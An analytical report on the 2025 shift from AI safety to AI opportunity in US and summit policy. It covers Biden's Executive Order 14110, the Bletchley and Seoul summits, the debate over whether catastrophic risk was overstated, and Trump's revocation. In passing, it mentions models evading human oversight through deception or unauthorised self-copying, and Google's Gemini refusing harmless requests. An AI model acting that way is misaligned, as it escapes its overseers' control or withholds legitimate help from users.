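# The 2025 shift from AI safety to AI opportunity in US and summit policy

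## The safety agenda of 2023 and 2024

In January and February 2025, three governments changed their policies on artificial intelligence (AI), or at least how they described them. President Donald Trump revoked the main American executive order on AI. France hosted the third in a series of international summits that had begun under the title "AI safety", and called it the AI Action Summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Around this time, officials talked less about preventing harm and more about investment, adoption, jobs and national advantage, a framing this report calls "AI opportunity".

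Some of those who welcomed the change thought that earlier policy had rested on exaggerated fears of catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties, societal collapse or human extinction. This criticism, here called the overstatement claim, takes three forms: that the forecast is wrong, that it may be right but other things matter more, or that the people who warn have a suspect motive. The overstatement claim may have helped move governments, or it may only have given them a public justification for a shift driven by party politics, industry money, rivalry with China, trade disputes and the wish for growth. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the governments were moving away from.

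### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register and opens with eight principles. The first is safety and security, and the other seven cover competition and innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

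Section 4.2, the part most directly relevant to catastrophic risk, required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". A model met the definition if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), worked across a wide range of contexts, and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The section gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically; and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

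Abilities of that kind are hard to establish before a model exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical peak, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

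Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model's weights, how they protected both against theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

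Biden based the disclosure requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry in the name of national defence. He invoked it to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which let him bind private companies without waiting for Congress. Section 4.2 required only disclosure from these companies, setting no standard that a model had to meet and giving the Commerce Department no power to hold back a release. Under a separate emergency-powers law, it also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

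Most of the order dealt with matters other than the 10^26 threshold, including civil rights, labour and the government's own use of AI. Biden told the Attorney General to report on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime forecasting, and told other departments to issue guidance on discrimination in automated hiring and tenant screening. He also asked for a study of how federal programmes could support workers displaced by AI, ordered best practices for employers, and endorsed collective bargaining as a way for workers to share in the gains. The White House budget office had to make each agency appoint a Chief AI Officer, and had to set minimum practices for any federal use of AI that affects people's rights or safety, including checks for algorithmic discrimination and a way to reach a human decision-maker.

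The 2023 agenda also promoted opportunity. Biden directed support to small AI businesses, sought to attract foreign talent, and discouraged agencies from imposing broad bans on generative AI. The policy change in 2025 was therefore smaller than a shift from pure caution would have been.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Two days after Biden signed, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed that such models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories made a non-binding promise to build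 a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, suited to their own circumstances.

According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group went further on the second day and backed closer work between governments and the companies building AI. The group consisted of ten countries, the European Union and developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the French company Mistral AI. China was not part of it. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes this work as state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. The participants also supported an international scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

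The same summary lists ideas that the participants discussed but put off: presuming a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models early in training, and requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. These were the most far-reaching proposals of the safety agenda at its height, and no government at Bletchley committed to any of them.

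The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three texts, which appear together in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be "interrelated goals", so safety was now one of three stated aims. They also stated their intention to build a network of national institutes for the science of AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union then addressed how much risk is too much. They said a model could pose severe risks if it could give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds for such risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit,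 in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop thresholds together.

Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and Mistral AI, made similar promises. In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, again by the time of the French summit. A UK government press release quotes the most demanding clause, under which a company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and the companies would set their own thresholds with outside advice.

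So much of the work begun in Seoul was due at the summit in France. The Seoul leaders' declaration of May 2024 already called it the "AI Action Summit", half a year before the American election.

The United States had done much to build this safety agenda. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Jakub Kraus (2025) cites Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, who said that a 2023 G7 code of conduct drew heavily on promises companies had first made to the Biden White House. Because the agenda relied so much on one administration, it was vulnerable when a new one took over.

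### The two institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a government taskforce that had started in 2023 with £100 million. Its mission, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced models, carry out research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. The first tests were to cover four areas:

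- abilities that help people to do harm, such as weapons-making and cyber-attack
- effects on society, including biased outputs, privacy harms and damage to democracy
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- loss of human control

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) was not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. It depended on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Even so, after almost eight months of work, including its time as the taskforce, it reported that it had begun testing models before release and had hired 23 technical researchers.

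The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American counterpart in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* and placed it inside NIST. In *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the law firm Akin Gump listed the institute's tasks: setting standards for testing models, developing ways to evaluate and mitigate risks, authenticating AI-generated content, protecting privacy, and mitigating algorithmic discrimination. A year after Biden's order, the department counted about 280 members in the consortium it had formed around the institute's work. As in Britain, the institute was meant mainly to produce knowledge. The department summarised its strategic vision as resting on two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science.

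### Two agendas under one word

Both institutes included bias as well as weapons in their lists of risks. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak's government described risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The Bletchley signatories also affirmed the urgency of fairness, privacy and bias mitigation before discussing catastrophic risks.

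Biden's order separated safety from discrimination more clearly than most policy documents did. It put weapons and loss of control under safety and security, and discrimination under equity and civil rights. The separation was incomplete, because Biden also told the health department to set up an "AI safety program" that would record clinical errors, including harm through bias or discrimination.

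There were decent reasons for the combination. Participants at Bletchley disagreed about which risks should come first, and many thought governments should tackle present and future harms together. A broad definition let them all sign. It also let critics of half the package attack all of it under a single name.

The two agendas are logically independent. Someone can fear engineered pandemics and still oppose federal guidance on tenant screening, or the reverse. In its July 2024 platform, quoted by TIME, the Republican Party accused Biden's order of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That phrase fits the order's civil-rights provisions much better than its reports on biological weapons, but the platform does not make clear which provisions the party meant. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order, expressed concern to TIME that the Trump campaign might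 mean the national-security safeguards. Kraus reports that in April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz similarly accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship around race and gender. A politician who rejects "safety" in this sense may have no view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

### How to tell a driver from a justification

A reason is a driver if the decision would have been different without it, and a justification if it is offered for a decision that would have been taken anyway. Kraus names the Trump administration's influence, geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success among the chief forces behind the shift. Kraus does not list a belief that the warnings were false, although the record of success comes close to it. Four tests help determine whether that belief was a driver of each decision.

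In July 2024, Republicans promised to cancel Biden's order. The Chinese company DeepSeek did not alarm Washington with its R1 model until January 2025, so R1 cannot have caused that promise, whatever its later effect. But an argument that came before a decision did not necessarily cause it either. Doubts about AI risks already existed in 2023, and for a time policy went the other way. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, conceded in AISI's founding paper that the existence of some risks was "more contentious and polarising", and founded the institute anyway.

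If decision-makers said they dropped precautions because the warnings were false, that may have been only a justification, since politicians pick reasons to suit an audience. If they never said so, that is probably better evidence that they didn't believe it, because a government that thought the warnings false would be expected to use such an easy defence.

Officials' earlier statements, their budgets, and what they kept doing afterwards are evidence of whether the claim fits their beliefs. A minister who calls the danger imaginary while paying staff to test whether models can help with biological weapons does not seem to believe his own speech. Officials in the same government can disagree, and an adviser's beliefs count only if the adviser helped make the decision. The three forms of the overstatement claim need separate treatment here, because a minister can take the forecast of catastrophe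 seriously and still give growth higher priority.

If governments that lacked the belief made the same decision, something else was enough to produce it, at least in those countries. Kraus reasons this way about Trump's influence. France joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding European rules on general-purpose models, and it began planning its summit well before Trump's election, so his return cannot explain the French turn. The comparison is less reliable when governments react to one another. Kraus also suggests that leaders anxious to soothe relations with Trump might hesitate to press AI policies he disliked. Such leaders could act in line with a belief they did not share. The comparison is therefore most reliable for decisions made before January 2025.

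A last difficulty is that a decision can have two reasons, each of them sufficient. Removing either one would not change the decision, so neither counts as a driver under the strict definition, even if the people involved sincerely held both.

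## The case that catastrophic risk was overstated, 2023 to 2024

People have objected to the AI safety agenda since it began. In May 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the research team Google Brain, replied within days that he saw no "meaningful risk" of extinction, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. Of the sceptics who spoke up over the next eighteen months, some thought governments should leave AI alone, while others wanted much stricter rules for the systems already in use.

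### Today's systems as evidence

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was among the best-known critics of the forecast of catastrophe. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who were both warning of catastrophe by 2023. In June 2023, LeCun called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. That October, according to Gizmodo, he said that no system could yet learn as well as a cat, and that regulating AI at that point would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

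Ng made a similar case to senators in December. He considers AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and described fears of catastrophe as "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023). He also tried unsuccessfully to persuade ChatGPT to kill everyone, as Thubron recounts in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*.

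In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive. If he were right, no amount of progress would make AI dangerous in this way. But a model that deceives its overseers is a problem whether or not it counts as alive, and Biden's executive order defined the danger by what a model can do.

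LeCun's more careful argument assumes that a system would need abilities far beyond those of 2023 to escape human control, and that governments will have time to act once those abilities appear. Bengio's evidence bears on the second assumption. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) reminded the senators who had heard Ng that the most advanced model of 2019, GPT-2, "could not reliably count to ten". When models change that fast, testing a 2023 chatbot is little guide to the systems of four years later.

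Ng's experiment also tested for an extreme ability, destroying humanity on request. A model without that ability could still help an amateur make a biological weapon, which would be bad enough. However, Bengio's trend shows only that capabilities were growing quickly, not whether more capable systems would resist control.

### Low probabilities and unknown ones

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, criticised estimates of existential risk in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They asked how a forecaster who puts the risk at, say, 10% could justify that figure to a sceptic.

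Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents by similar drivers, but extinction through AI has no comparable record. The usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A theory can sometimes make up for a missing record. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any they have seen strike, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, but they have no such theory for technological progress or government.

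Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend on the forecaster's own judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, was 0.38%. Participants had months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

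Narayanan and Kapoor used a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's good record on other questions would not tell a government whether to trust their estimates of catastrophic AI risk. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she rates a one-in-a-million event ten thousand times too high. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and even then the difference lowers her accuracy score very little.

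The second forecaster's average disadvantage is on the order of 0.01², or one ten-thousandth of a point, under the logarithmic score, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Chance moves scores by far more than that, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so establishing that she is the worse forecaster would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

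So a forecaster could greatly overestimate tiny risks without anyone being able to tell from her record. That doesn't mean forecasters are doing so, but Narayanan and Kapoor gave several reasons to suspect it. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting circles overlap with effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Scoring rules also push estimates up, since the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens.

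They accepted that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but found those reasons less persuasive and set them aside, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. Much of the disagreement is about this principle of government, which no discovery about AI could settle. Someone who thinks the burden falls on companies building a possibly dangerous product can accept every step of the statistical argument and still favour restrictions.

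Commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could be confident in their claim that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase it. Englander added that the same doubt applies to anyone who is sure that restrictions would help.

Ng and LeCun held that the probability of an AI catastrophe was low. If they were right, governments could spend their effort elsewhere. Saying that the probability is unknown is a different claim and supports different policies. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, shows how easily an unknown probability can be mistaken for a low one. Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny probability of extinction, but that figure would describe current technology,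 while the warnings are about future systems.

If the probability of catastrophe is unknown, finding out more is valuable, so politicians are wrong to cite the unreliability of the forecasts as a reason to stop testing. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible, and policymaking that responds faster to new evidence. The disclosure rules in Biden's order arguably meet that standard.

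### Distant dangers and present ones

Many critics argued about priorities without saying how likely a catastrophe was. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports LeCun as saying that talk of superintelligence wiping out humanity diverted attention from real and imminent harms such as the exploitation of workers. Vice President Kamala Harris made the point more gently in London during the week of the Bletchley summit. She described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" According to Fortune, she also acknowledged the need to consider threats to humanity as a whole.

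The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, restated this argument in 2025. It also argued that warnings of existential risk advertise AI as all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China, and reduce the debate to whether development should speed up or slow down. As a result, it said, questions about who controls AI and whether it works get less attention.

Others thought fear was getting in the way of AI's benefits. Andreessen predicted patient AI tutors for every child, faster science and cheaper goods, and called developing AI "a moral obligation". He and AI Now both objected to the attention given to catastrophic risk, but AI Now wanted more constraints on companies and Andreessen wanted fewer. A minister who says the safety agenda has its priorities wrong could therefore want more constraints or fewer.

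The argument about present harms assumes that attention to catastrophic risk comes at their expense. The 2023 record only partly supports this, since Biden's executive order and Britain's AI Safety Institute each addressed both kinds of harm. But staff and summit time are limited, so the two do compete to some extent.

The case for prioritizing present harms also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a catastrophe could kill billions of people, so even a 1% chance would justify drastic measures if anyone could defend that estimate. Someone who ranks present harms first is therefore assuming that the risk is much smaller than 1%, that governments shouldn't act on such estimates, or that the available measures would do little to reduce the risk. Critics who argued for putting present harms first did not always say which of these they assumed.

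### Who gains from the warnings

Andreessen's June 2023 essay also expressed suspicion about the motives behind calls for AI regulation, using a term from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition in the 1920s, devout Christians supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink was ruining the country, and criminals profited by selling it illegally. In the AI debate, his Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if new rules protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and cited the growth of the biggest banks after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the 2008 financial crisis.

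Tech Newsday reports that LeCun made the same charge against Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, accusing them of attempting regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them. He also blamed a "superiority complex" at leading companies, which in his view believed that only they could develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

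The economic part of the argument is sound. Complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so rules can protect incumbents even when regulators mean well. Requiring a licence to train models would be the clearest example. A high threshold, like the one for general-purpose models in Biden's order, weakens this effect. Small developers could still suffer indirectly if a large company stopped releasing the open models they build on.

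People who profit from warning about AI may still be right about the danger. Andreessen accepted this, writing that it wasn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives". He then questioned the Baptists' motives too, said that AI safety researchers earned their living as "doomers", and compared the movement to an apocalypse cult. The writer Alan Jacobs, in his annotations to the essay, complained that Andreessen never assessed the warnings on their merits as he had promised, although Jacobs himself saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

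The charge of self-interest does not fit some of those who issued warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio was a university professor. The sceptics had interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta, which released its models openly and stood to lose from limits on open release. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and his firm invested in start-ups. Both sides can be suspected of self-interest, so the suspicion is no reason to favour either.

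Andreessen also conceded, though some of his admirers overlook it, that AI would make it easier for "criminals, terrorists, and hostile governments" to do bad things. That covers much of what governments would later call AI security. He disputed warnings about loss of control and opposed rules about biased or false output, which he regarded as censorship by "thought police".

### How the argument reached politicians

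Andreessen wrote with politicians in mind. He said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. A year later, he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had endorsed Donald Trump and discussed AI policy with him over dinner.

Senators also heard experts dispute the forecast of catastrophe. On 6 December 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties held a forum on long-term risks. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside the first hour for the risks and the second for possible solutions. Ng, Bengio and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, all submitted statements. Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, argued that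 most doomsday scenarios rest on the idea of a "God-like" AI, and that this idea was misleading. Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panellists had taken a calmer approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

In public, they mostly repeated the argument about motives. JD Vance, then a senator for Ohio, used it at a hearing on privacy and AI on 11 July 2024, four days before Trump chose him as his running mate. In the official record (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-732*), Vance begins by admitting to "a number of issues I worry about", such as predators using convincing chatbots to reach children. He then says that this legitimate concern was being used to justify attempts at overregulation that would "entrench the tech incumbents". He said the chief executives of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers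 and ask for quick regulation, and he suspected that the resulting rules would suit those companies better than consumers.

Vance's example was a present harm, and his argument would be just as strong if the long-term danger were real. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, and he did not say that the forecasts had failed. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made that claim in August 2025.

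Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri was blunter at the same hearing. According to the transcript at Tech Policy Press, he said the largest companies support sweeping regulations because only they can comply with them. He described an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and big technology companies. He also feared that AI rules were a way to silence political opponents, an objection similar to Andreessen's about speech.

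Their witness was Morgan Reed, who represented makers of small apps and had their interests to protect. He agreed that companies with large compliance budgets would behave this way, and warned that licences for language models would go to firms worth trillions of dollars.

The argument appeals to politicians because it requires no view on how AI will develop and lets them present opposition to regulation as a defence of small business against big business. But it may commit them to more than they want. When Vance, who had once called for the break-up of Google, repeated it in Paris in February 2025, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green replied in *Expert Comment* that anyone worried about dominant companies should also want vigorous antitrust enforcement. They doubted that the new administration would pursue it, and suggested judging the argument's sincerity by whether it did.

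### The veto of SB 1047

A California bill tested the theory that large companies wanted safety rules. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write plans to prevent catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have submitted the plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. They would also have needed a way to turn off any model under their direct control. The State Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9 on 28 August 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

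Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Anthropic and Elon Musk supported it cautiously. If safety rules favoured incumbents, the incumbents should have welcomed the bill, but its opponents included two of the three companies whose leaders LeCun had accused. They may have wanted federal licences and disliked state liability, in which case the charge might survive in a narrower form, but it was a poor general explanation of why people warn about AI.

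Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it selected models by their cost and the amount of computation used to train them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that a law aimed only at large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even basic uses of a large model, whether or not it was deployed in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and he worried about holding back innovation.

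These reasons support different policies. If small models may be just as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to cover both, but the veto left both uncovered. Regulating AI by where it is used makes sense for systems that decide on loans or medical care. It makes less sense for weapons, because a model that can help with a pathogen is dangerous wherever someone uses it. Michigan Public (2024) reported Wiener's complaint that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

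Newsom still considered the risk real. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He said that safety protocols "must be adopted", and cited the US AI Safety Institute as an example of the evidence-based work he wanted. He then asked a group of researchers to help design new rules. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had campaigned against the bill and whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

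Newsom's veto came five weeks before Trump's re-election, so the new administration could not have caused it. Newsom may have had reasons he left out of his message, which began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he could have justified the veto by calling the danger imaginary, and he explicitly rejected that argument. In California, concern for innovation and doubts about the bill's design, perhaps with some industry pressure, were enough to stop a law on catastrophic risk without any claim that the risk wasn't real.

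## Trump's promise to cancel Biden's AI order, and its revocation

On 2 December 2023, at a campaign rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Trump first promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which Biden had signed 33 days earlier. AI was a side issue at the rally, which Trump, then facing 91 criminal charges, used to argue that Biden was the real threat to American democracy (CNN, 2023). He made a similar complaint about AI, saying he would cancel the order once re-elected and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*.

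The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden’s executive order* reports that, as evidence, Trump told the crowd that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's Homeland Security Secretary, had "admitted" that week to "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against Americans for their political speech. Mayorkas had talked about AI that Tuesday at a conference in Washington. According to Axios' *Mayorkas* (2023), he described software that spots unusual traffic at the Mexican border to help find fentanyl, and AI-generated pictures of how missing children might look years later. He also discussed cyber-attacks and called for public education in digital literacy. Defense One's *DHS aims to lead in fight against ‘adversarial’ AI* (2023) quotes him on defending the country against hostile uses of AI. Axios reports no admission like the one Trump described; the closest remark is the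 one about digital literacy.

Biden's AI order had little to do with Republicans' longer-running quarrel with the government over online speech. The Washington Examiner mentions one part of that quarrel, their attacks on federal funding for iVerify, a United Nations programme that helps developing countries identify false claims. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* pointed out in July 2024 that the order left content moderation alone, apart from encouraging watermarks and standards for AI-generated material. Cancelling it would not have stopped officials from asking social media companies to remove posts.

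In February 2024, Trump called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" in a Fox Business interview and said there was "no real solution", according to The Hill's *Trump*. He had already promised to cancel the order by then. He was mainly thinking of deepfakes, having seen a fake version of himself promoting a product, so the remark doesn't show that he accepted warnings about extinction. But it suggests he didn't think the public's fears about AI were baseless.

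### The complaint about "woke AI"

That same month, Google gave conservatives their best-known example of political bias in AI. Its Gemini chatbot had recently begun making images of people, and some showed historical figures as the wrong race. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", a term conservatives use for what they see as excessive concern with race, gender and social justice. Google paused the image feature.

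In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, called the images "embarrassing and wrong" and explained what had happened. Because Google has users all over the world, it had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players or a person walking a dog. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

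Trump made the complaint official in July 2025 with the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order on which language models agencies may buy. He wrote that one major model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its training put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. The order does not name the company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the example to Gemini and a similar Meta tool, Imagine. Trump also cited a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but would do so for other races, and one that told a user not to "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

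The complaint has some merit, since Google admitted the error and a government has good reason not to buy software that gets history wrong. It is much less clear why the error counted against Biden's order. Raghavan traced the images to Google's own product decisions and did not mention regulation. The order's civil-rights provisions may have encouraged companies to build the same values into their products, but the Gemini affair is poor evidence that they did.

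Google trained a product for one purpose and got behaviour it had not intended and did not notice in time. This is a mild version of a problem that worries safety researchers, so the affair is also not evidence that warnings about AI were exaggerated.

### The platform, and who made AI partisan

The Republican National Committee's executive committee approved a new platform on 8 July 2024, and delegates adopted it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The Republican Party (2024) gave AI two sentences in the chapter on the economy, between cryptocurrency and space, and left it out of the platform's twenty opening promises. The party's first reason for repealing Biden's order was now lost innovation, followed by the "Radical Leftwing ideas" it said Biden had imposed. Support for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" replaced the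 earlier complaint about censorship. The party called Biden's order "dangerous" but expressed no view on whether AI itself was dangerous.

The committee gave Defense One no further explanation of why it wanted repeal. Polling suggests that Republicans disliked parts of the order, but not its safety testing. In an autumn 2023 Ipsos poll, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's measures, including standards and tests to make AI safe. Only 39% of Republicans supported making it easier for highly skilled immigrants to come to the US, and the measures on AI in criminal justice and health care were also less popular with them. A candidate seeking Republican votes therefore had little reason to attack safety testing in particular, but he could attack the order as a whole.

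Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Biden for the partisanship. In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he argued that Biden had claimed too much authority over AI for himself, which "quickly politicized this issue" and ended growing cooperation between the parties on legislation. He said Biden should have gone to Congress first. In the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he described the Republican platform as the predictable backlash to making AI law "by executive decree".

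Biden's use of an executive order made the policy easy to undo, since Trump could cancel it without Congress. A policy identified with one president is also a natural target for his opponent.

It is harder to believe that Biden would have got a law by waiting. Senators from both parties were still holding their joint forums in December 2023, after the order, and Congress had passed nothing substantial on AI by July 2024. Presidents also don't always retaliate against their predecessors' executive orders on AI. Trump signed some in his first term, and Biden left in place one from December 2020 on the government's own use of AI, which Trump then built on in 2025. But that order placed no duties on AI companies, so it doesn't refute Thierer's complaint about how far Biden went. At Cedar Rapids, Trump had complained of censorship, and he would probably have made the same complaint about a law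 that Democrats had passed.

### Two executive orders, three days apart

Trump cancelled Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as part of a bulk cancellation of Biden's orders and memoranda in Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He put the total at 78 in a follow-up order that March, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order is 59th on the list, between one on Covid-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In his introduction, Trump condemned DEI, open borders and "climate extremism", but gave no reason related to AI.

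The second order, number 14179, followed on 23 January. In it, Trump announced that he was revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives" (White House, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But no section cancels anything by name, and he calls Biden's order "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), wrongly credited the new order with revoking Biden's. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March, Trump informed Congress that Order 14148 had revoked Biden's Order 14110. The letter was needed because Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Trump added that this emergency remained in effect.

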